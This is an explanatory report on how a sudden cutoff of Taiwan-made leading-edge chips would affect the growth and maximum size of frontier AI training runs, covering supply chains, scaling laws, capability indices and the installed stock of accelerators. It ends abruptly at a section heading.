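# How a cutoff of leading-edge chips would affect the growth and the size of frontier AI training runs

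## What would a leading-edge chip cutoff stop, and what would it leave running?

Developers train large AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and most new ones are made in Taiwan. A leading-edge chip cutoff is a sudden and lasting loss of most of this new supply. The world's computing power for AI, which has been growing several-fold a year, would then stop growing or nearly stop. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and most of them are not being used for any one company's largest training run. Their owners could pool them, run them for longer or take them off other jobs. Training runs could therefore keep getting larger for a while after the cutoff.

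A model learns during training, when chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Running the finished model, to answer users or do work, is called inference. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOPs used to train it.

### The chips and their makers

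An accelerator is a chip designed for this arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), but Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training. The H100 is also a convenient unit for comparing mixed collections of chips. A collection with the combined peak speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, or H100e.

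An accelerator has three parts that are hard to make. One is the logic die, which does the computing. A factory, or fab, prints dozens of these dies on a twelve-inch silicon wafer. Each generation of the manufacturing process, or "process node", has a label such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The label no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and more computing for the same electricity. "Leading-edge" here means about 5 nm and below. According to the research group Epoch AI, the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use dies from the 5 nm or 3 nm families.

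High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits next to the logic die and feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in quantity. The remaining step is advanced packaging, which mounts logic and memory on a common base. The dominant method is Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), which belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the firm that also makes the logic dies. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes CoWoS as part of nearly every major AI chip.

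The AI industry uses very different shares of these three supplies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its leading-edge logic. Phones and other products used the rest of the logic. If half of the logic wafers disappeared and nothing else did, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for what remained, and accelerator production might hardly fall. They could make up much less of a loss in packaging or HBM this way, because they already buy nearly all of both. The share of logic left for them to take from other buyers has also been shrinking. CNAS found in May 2026 that AI demand was running up against TSMC's total capacity on some lines, above all at 3 nm.

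Published figures for Taiwan's share vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The usual figure for TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is 90%, which CNAS uses. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts it above 90%, and Epoch AI, counting only capacity at 5 nm and below, uses a range of 85% to 95%. These are shares for a company that now also makes 4 nm chips in Arizona, but Stimson's *All-In on AI* also gives about 90% for the most advanced logic physically made in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis republished by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates from 2024 capacity data that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic. Its figure is probably lower because its category includes older processes and more of the factories elsewhere. The higher figures are more relevant to accelerators.

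TSMC's share of industry revenue does not show how many accelerators a cutoff would remove. The company took a record 72.5% of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects a 44% share for the year, using a broader definition of the industry.

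The dependence on Taiwan extends beyond TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and that AMD's competing Helios system relies on several Taiwanese packaging and server companies. A fab in Arizona or South Korea can therefore keep producing good wafers that can't be turned into working machines because a part or process step is available at scale only from Taiwan.

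### How the supply could stop

Mickle reported in the *New York Times* article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that American security officials have for years warned executives at Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, in secret briefings, that a Chinese blockade could cut off their chips. A cutoff could also happen in other ways, and the cause affects how long the loss lasts.

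A blockade might leave Taiwan's fabs intact, but finished chips could not leave the island and materials could not enter it. Bloomberg Economics estimates that global chip inventories would run out within weeks and that output of advanced electronics such as smartphones would fall by 60%. It models a full-year blockade for simplicity but expects a real one to end much sooner. Fabs that had stood idle could need months to resume exports after the blockade ended. A blockade of a few months would delay the growth of computing power but would not count as a cutoff in the sense used here.

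A war would more clearly disrupt chip production. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to its economic centres, so even precise strikes could damage fabs. Cyberattacks or severed cables could cut off the utilities that fabs need, and engineers might not come to work. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war, production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75%, because export controls and broken shipping routes would add to the loss of Taiwan's own output. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip manufacturing.

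Taiwan also lies in an earthquake zone. An earthquake would leave the engineers, foreign suppliers and shipping lanes mostly in place, so it would cause a cutoff only if it wrecked a large part of the leading fabs at once. A loss could also be partial, ranging from a few damaged plants to the end of all chip production on the island while plants in Arizona and those of Samsung and Intel keep running.

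The forum essay cites two very different estimates of how long a cutoff would set back chip production. The first is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The second, from a 2022 discussion of how a war in Taiwan would affect the chip industry, is that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second estimate looks too pessimistic if factories outside Taiwan survive, since Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). It is more plausible if those factories cannot run without Taiwanese inputs. According to CNAS, a new fab takes two to four years to build in normal times, and a loss of even a few years makes the scenario worth analyzing.

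This is a scenario, not a forecast. Bloomberg Economics thinks war is probably not imminent and considers a further rise in tension the most likely of its five scenarios. When the forum essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought the 2027 figure was a bit high, but complains that forecasts of AI progress mostly leave out such a shock.

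### Stock and flow

In the same 2022 discussion, a specialist in semiconductor policy gave an early description of what a cutoff would do to AI. He said that without Taiwan, server operators would have only the chips they already had, and cloud computing would basically stop growing. He meant this as a disaster, but the operators would still have a very large amount of working equipment.

A cutoff would stop the flow of new accelerators, measured as the computing power that arrives over a period such as a year. It would leave the installed stock running, which is all the accelerators in working order in data centres on a given date. That stock would shrink slowly as chips failed and owners retired them, and scarcity would slow the decline further. When memory ran short in 2026, CNAS notes, Meta announced that it would keep some of its older data centres in service for longer than planned,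 and renting an H100 had become more expensive than it was several years earlier.

A reader of the 2022 discussion asked how a year's production of computing power compares with everything made in all the years before. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the reader worked out, then each 18 months of output would have to equal the whole existing supply, and this seemed too extreme to believe. For chips of all kinds the doubt may have been justified. For AI accelerators the truth is more extreme. CNAS puts the growth of AI computing production at more than three times a year. Suppose that it is exactly three and has been steady. If this year's flow is F, last year's was F/3, the year before's F/9, and so on, and the sum of the series is

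F × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ...) = 1.5 F.

This year's chips then make up two thirds of all the accelerator computing power ever produced, and that total doubles in under eight months. Real growth has been less regular, but the proportion is roughly right.

A cutoff would therefore hurt quickly. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 100 units of computing power, and that this total has been tripling every year. If that growth continued, the total would reach 300 units after one year, 900 after two and 2,700 after three. With no new chips it would stay at 100, which by the third year would be one twenty-seventh of the expected amount. But two thirds of those 100 units would have been added in the year before the cutoff, so most of the computing power would be in chips of recent design, and the stock as a whole would have most of its working life ahead.

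### Why growth would not end on the first day

Chips already in the supply chain would still reach data centres after a cutoff. Epoch AI assumes that a logic die leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator reaches its buyer, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks, and that memory and packaging come in about eight weeks before the sale. The buyer still has to mount the accelerators in servers, connect the racks and supply them with power and cooling. A reasonable rough estimate for the whole process, from fab to working data centre, is one to two quarters, though a building that is behind schedule can lengthen it.

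Nvidia's inventory in late January 2026 was valued at $21.4 billion at manufacturing cost. Finished products made up $8.8 billion, chips still in production another $8.8 billion, and raw materials the rest. Epoch AI attributes between 70% and 80% of the total inventory value to GPUs. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for customers in China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so this stock came to about 700,000 H100e.

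If the stock of chips had been tripling each year and every chip already in the pipeline arrived, the stock would grow by about another 30% in one quarter and about 70% in two. These figures are close to an upper limit, because half-finished chips tend to sit on packaging lines in Taiwan, where a blockade would trap them and a war might destroy them. Some finished chips would also be in Taiwan, waiting to go into servers. Chips already in American warehouses would be safe. The stock would therefore end up somewhat larger than it was on the day of the cutoff, and it would grow more after an earthquake or an orderly halt than after an invasion.

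### Level effects and growth-rate effects

Suppose the owner of the tub has been filling a 5-litre bucket from it and finds a way to fill a 50-litre one. The largest bucket is now ten times as big, but next year it is still 50 litres. This is a level effect, meaning that a quantity jumps once and then grows at the same rate as it would have anyway. Closing the tap is a growth-rate effect, because it changes how fast the water rises in every later year. The distinction comes from growth economics. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, a country that saves more becomes richer but does not grow any faster in the long run.

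Level effects can be large, and it helps to express them in time. If a measure enlarges the biggest feasible training run by a factor k, and runs used to grow by a factor g each year, the gain equals ln k / ln g years of growth at the old rate. For example, if runs used to triple each year, a tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of growth.

After a partial loss, whether the remaining fabs can expand matters more over several years than how many of them there are on the first day. If a crisis removes 62% of the flow, the Bloomberg Economics figure for cutting-edge logic, and the surviving 38% keeps tripling every year, the stock ends up at 38% of its old path and stays there. That is a level effect, equal to a delay of less than eleven months, and hardly anybody would notice it in a chart covering a decade. If the surviving output stays flat instead, growth slows sharply. In the tub of 100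 litres, last year's inflow was about 67 litres, so the survivors supply about 25 a year. The tub holds 125 litres after one year, 150 after two and 175 after three, when it would otherwise have held 2,700. Growth drops from 200% a year to 25%, then 20%, then 17%, and keeps falling.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

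Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run uses. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) give 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The four numbers multiply, so improvements in them do too. Using three times as many chips for twice as long makes a run six times as large. But if the extra chips are in distant data centres and communication delays halve utilisation, the run is only three times as large.

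A cutoff fixes the total number of chips, apart from those still in the supply pipeline and those the surviving fabs add. It also fixes their peak speed, since no factory could make better designs. A developer can still change how many of the existing chips go into one run, how well the run uses them and how long it lasts. The first two have hard limits, because a run cannot use more than every existing chip or more than each chip's full speed. A run's length has no such limit, but each doubling takes more added time than the last. A developer who has stretched a run from three months to six must stretch the next one to a year to double its compute again.

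## Does capability follow the logarithm of training compute?

A bigger training run is useful only if it produces a better model. The usual assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

score = a + b ln C.

In the equation score = a + b ln C, C is training compute in FLOP, and a and b are constants. Multiplying C by ten adds b ln 10, or about 2.3b, to the score, whatever the starting value of C. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP therefore raises the score as much as going from 10^26 to 10^27, although the second step takes ten times as much extra compute. The equation applies to fixed software. Better training methods raise a, so the same compute gives a higher score.

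Capability has no natural unit like the metre, so the assumption can be true on one scale and false on another.

### From loss to capability

The idea comes from research on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effect of the model's size from that of the amount of training data, in what the field calls the Chinchilla scaling laws. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest follows a power law, which Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write as

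L = A × C^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln A − α ln C, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving this loss takes roughly 90 times more compute, which makes α about 0.15 and the reduction per tenfold increase about 30%. If the reducible loss starts at 1, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34. Each improvement is smaller in absolute terms, but ln L falls by the same amount each time, so −ln L fits the assumption exactly for as long as the power law holds.

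Users care about whether a model can answer their questions, and that ability follows a differently shaped curve. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token has to be right. The chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), so the chance of getting them all right is e^(−LT). With a 100-token answer and L at 0.04, the model answers 2% of questions correctly. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise this to 6%, 14%, 25%, 38%, 51% and 62%. The gain from each increase grows from 4 points to 13, then shrinks as the score approaches 100%. Real questions are more complicated, but researchers usually find an S-shaped curve when they plot benchmark scores against log compute, so a percentage score can follow the logarithmic rule only in the middle of its range.

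An index built from many benchmarks of different difficulty can avoid the ceiling on a single benchmark's scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and assumes that scores follow an S-curve in capability minus difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

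Ho and colleagues did not use compute data in the fit. When they plotted the capability scores of Meta's Llama models against log compute, the points within each generation lay roughly on a line. Converted to the ECI's scale, the slopes are about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first Llama models, 11 for Llama 2 and 7 for Llama 3.1. The spacing of the scale still depends on the assumed S-curve, so ten points near the top may not represent the same difference in ability as ten points lower down.

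METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different scale. Its "time horizon" is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. If a task has n steps and the model fails each one with a small probability ε, it finishes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. This falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. And since the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute:

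horizon = B × C^γ, or ln(horizon) = ln B + γ ln C.

The logarithm of the time horizon, not the horizon in minutes, rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon is also nearly linear in their capability index, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.85.

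The right scale depends on what the model is used for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. The first checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, while the second wants to hand over longer and longer tasks. More compute eventually makes almost no difference to the first engineer, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, but it keeps helping the second. A cutoff would matter most for work that models cannot yet do, so a scale without a ceiling is the better guide here.

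### A test with the software held fixed

Compute and software have improved together, so the history of AI is not a clean test of how capability depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore compares models of different sizes within the same family, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family used nearly the same methods for every size, so differences in capability within a family should come mostly from compute.

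For the Qwen models, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving these results less weight. They then fitted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute for the resulting 30 data points, using a single slope but a separate starting level for each pairing of family and benchmark. The slope accounted for most of the variation that remained after allowing for the different starting levels, with an R² of 0.906.

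The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), on the same body of text. The ratio of data to parameters therefore differed between sizes, and so did the efficiency of training. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's compute with the amount that would have reached the same loss at the ideal ratio. This raised R² to 0.949. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

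Some levelling-off remained even then. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits better still, with an R² of 0.972, though it also has an extra parameter to adjust. Epoch AI's index shows a similar bend. Its September 2026 scores for the three sizes of Llama 3.1 are 115, 125 and 129. On a fixed body of text, compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the compute. It gained 10 points, or 11 per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 to 405 billion took about six times the compute and gained 3.5 points, or less than 5 per tenfold increase. The models' different ratios of data to parameters probably explain part of the drop. The scores are also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 104 to 121 for the smallest model.

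Whitfill and colleagues needed this relation for a larger model of how compute drives software progress, and they do not consider their test of it decisive. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, both far behind today's best models. The 30 data points are also not independent, since the same models appear on several benchmarks.

### Regressions on hundreds of models

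*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers a much larger and less uniform sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It converts each model's score p on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which straightens out an S-curve. With release date and developer accounted for, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

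Compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. Compute mattered far more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to it. Growth in compute could account for the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B, the top model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the top model of their last.

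The slope is again lower for the largest models. Among the major developers' models, it was 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. This could mean that a tenfold increase in compute improves the larger models less than half as much as the smaller ones, but it could also result from errors in the compute figures. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the compute of their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for some of them, and random errors in the input flatten a regression line. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, looks much too high. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which came out several months later and which it lists as the largest known run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute assumed in the regression, it performed considerably better for its compute than the regression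 implies. The main conclusions still held when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with outside estimates.

One could instead look only at the best model at each level of compute. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that some levels have many more models than others, and that the best score partly reflects the number of attempts. Few developers can afford the largest runs, so the best result among them could fall below the trend simply because there are so few to choose from. The paper therefore fits the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute.

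There is less evidence for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, often on problems with checkable answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a straight line in log compute and an S-curve with a ceiling to performance as the compute for this training grew. Both fitted the observed range well. If a developer enlarged a run ten or a hundred times after a cutoff, the run would fall outside that range, where the two curves can differ widely.

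### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the reasoning models

The usual counterexample to the rule is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a very large run of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

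The index gives a milder picture. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two points above the trend for conventional models on its release date and 11 above GPT-4 from 2023. But OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. Reasoning was a cheaper way to improve models, and it had just become available when GPT-4.5 was released.

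GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the rule. It scored 150 in August 2025, although it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, they could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than it had.

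In terms of the equation, the new methods raised a. They show that the compute of the final run can explain very little of the progress over a few years, but not that b is small, since more compute might have helped GPT-5 as well. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. At 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase, a threefold increase would add 3 to 5 points on the index, but the frontier rose by about 24. This is hard to reconcile with a share of 80% to 90% for compute, although Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. Grok 4 also fits poorly, since it used a lot of compute but scored 146.9, no better than OpenAI's o3 from three months before. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

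The index's frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for conventional models. It would have risen along one straight line if compute and software had both improved at constant rates. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was almost exactly on the faster line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar break in three of four measures, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so make heavy use of reinforcement learning.

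Part of the acceleration may come from compute. Post-training started from such a small base that, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could multiply its compute tenfold every four months while total training compute hardly changed. Once post-training takes up a large share of the total, developers can keep scaling it only by making the whole run bigger.

The effect of a cutoff depends on how much a developer gains from more compute with the methods available at the time. The comparisons within model families come closest to measuring this. They support the logarithmic rule as an approximation, though it probably slightly overstates the gains from large increases in compute.

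### Turning a multiplier into years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. At a yearly growth factor g, a multiplier k is worth the number of years t for which g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives the conversion rule introduced earlier:

t = ln k / ln g.

| Multiplier k | Years of trend at g = 5 | Years of trend at g = 2.5 |
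|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is four to six times a year. Across that range a tenfold multiplier is worth 1.3 to 1.7 years of growth, so the uncertainty makes little difference. The slower rate in the table matters more, because a multiplier is worth more years when growth is slower. That rate is Epoch AI's figure for how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024, and it is lower than the more than threefold growth that CNAS reports for production. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a time, by taking a larger share of it or by running longer, but not indefinitely. Even without a cutoff, their growth would probably have slowed towards that of the chip supply.

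When the effects of several measures multiply, the years of growth they are worth add up. For example, a doubling and a tenfold gain together make a factor of 20, which at g = 5 is worth 0.43 + 1.43 = 1.86 years.

The formula applies however capability depends on compute. On the old trend, a run ten times as large would have come 1.4 years later, however good or bad the resulting model. The logarithmic rule adds the assumption that each of those years brings the same increase in capability. If the curve flattens at the top, a year gained there adds less capability than a year of earlier growth did.

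A year of compute growth also adds less capability than a year of overall AI progress, because software normally improves at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year and that software alone would have raised it by about 0.3, though that second figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. By their average slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, which equals about 0.7 years of overall progress, or half of the 1.4 years in the table.

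### Why a multiplier does not restore growth

Suppose a cutoff freezes the supply of chips, but developers find a way to make the largest run ten times bigger. With unchanged software, the score rises by b ln 10 and stays there. On the old trend, it would have risen by b ln 5 every year and matched that gain after 1.4 years. The shortfall is therefore 3.6 years of growth after five years and 8.6 after ten.

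Any finite multiplier k is a level effect, so a larger k only changes the number of years to subtract. A thousandfold gain equals 4.3 years of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year. To make up for ten years of that growth, developers would need a multiplier of 5^10, or almost ten million.

If developers needed three years to achieve the tenfold gain, the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year over that time, and a chart of training compute would show slower growth at first instead of a halt. The growth would end once they had exhausted the measure that produced the gain. To keep it going, they would need a source of compute that itself multiplies every year, as the output of the chip factories did before the cutoff.

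## How much larger than today's biggest training run is the installed stock?

The installed stock sets a high upper limit on the size of a training run. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 had been used for one 100-day run, that run would have been about 120 times as large as Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate. No developer could do this in practice, because the chips belong to many companies, are spread across many places and are needed for other work.

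### The stock and its growth

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total tripled during 2025, so they sold about 13 million of the 20 million that year.

Some of these chips were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it was down to weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale before the chips reach a data centre, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the gap between sale and operation was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. After a cutoff, owners would install the chips they had already received, so the installed stock would move closer to the number sold.

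The total has other, modest sources of error. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and it leaves out the smaller chip designers. Retirements can't matter much yet, because the sales it recorded for 2022 and 2023 come to only about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the total. Most of its estimates for particular chips and quarters could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is an approximate unit. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit but about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Most chips also double their speed in 8-bit, so a count in H100e is about the same in either format. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory or in the links between chips, which also affect the speed of a real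 training run.

Sales have continued to grow in 2026. The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year included that rush. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales for the quarter ending in July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs, by contrast, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

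If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e and bring the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 40 million would be running in early December. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

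### The largest site and the largest run

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the developer of Grok. In November 2026 Epoch AI put its capacity at 1.5 million H100e. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because two other Epoch AI publications together imply about 1.2 million. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese data centre, estimates that site at 81,000 H100e, and *AI data centers* puts the same site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

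The record rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 470,000 in December 2025. Epoch AI found that it was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Google has a site planned for 2 million H100e by October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. These plans depend on a supply of new chips. After a cutoff, the owners could still finish the buildings, but they could fill them only with chips from elsewhere.

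Even Colossus 2 holds less than 4% of the chips now running, and the rest are widely scattered. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If about 33 million H100e were running then, the average tracked site had roughly 170,000.

The largest training run is harder to establish than the largest site. The first run above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure is plausible because Colossus 1, xAI's first large site, had 200,000 H100e by February 2025 and could have done that much computing in 83 days at 35% utilisation.

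But Grok 4 is now 17 months old, and larger runs have almost certainly taken place since. Developers publish little about their training compute, and Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025. A developer with full use of the largest site in December 2025 could have reached 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times Grok 4's total. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The largest finished run is probably smaller than that, because Colossus 2 could do slightly less in 100 days even at its present size, which it reached only recently.

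### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the installed stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, mostly in its own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves around 7 million for the other three.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, so a list of owners does not reveal how much compute each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this separately for the five developers that probably have the most:

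| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

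The OpenAI estimate is the best supported, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of the Nvidia models OpenAI probably had, and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar number. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

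The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total if 16 million H100e were running. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Whether their share is below half depends somewhat on the installation lag, because the same medians would come to 51% if only 12 million H100e were running.

Other parts of the same companies use much of the remainder. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as firms that use Google's own models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's compute in recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see. Smaller AI developers also use some of the remainder, as do companies that run freely downloadable models or work on images, video, biology and robotics.

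After a cutoff, a developer that wanted more chips would therefore have to get them from other firms or from other divisions of its parent company. Firms can contract for chips on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. New chips were still arriving then, and such a lease would presumably cost much more once they had stopped.

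Pooling chips across national borders would be harder. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure for China, about 2.8 million H100e with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, partly because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The two countries seem unlikely to pool their chips for one model. Confining a run to the United States would reduce the available stock to 72% of its size, a loss equal to only 0.2 years of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year.

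### The gross ceiling

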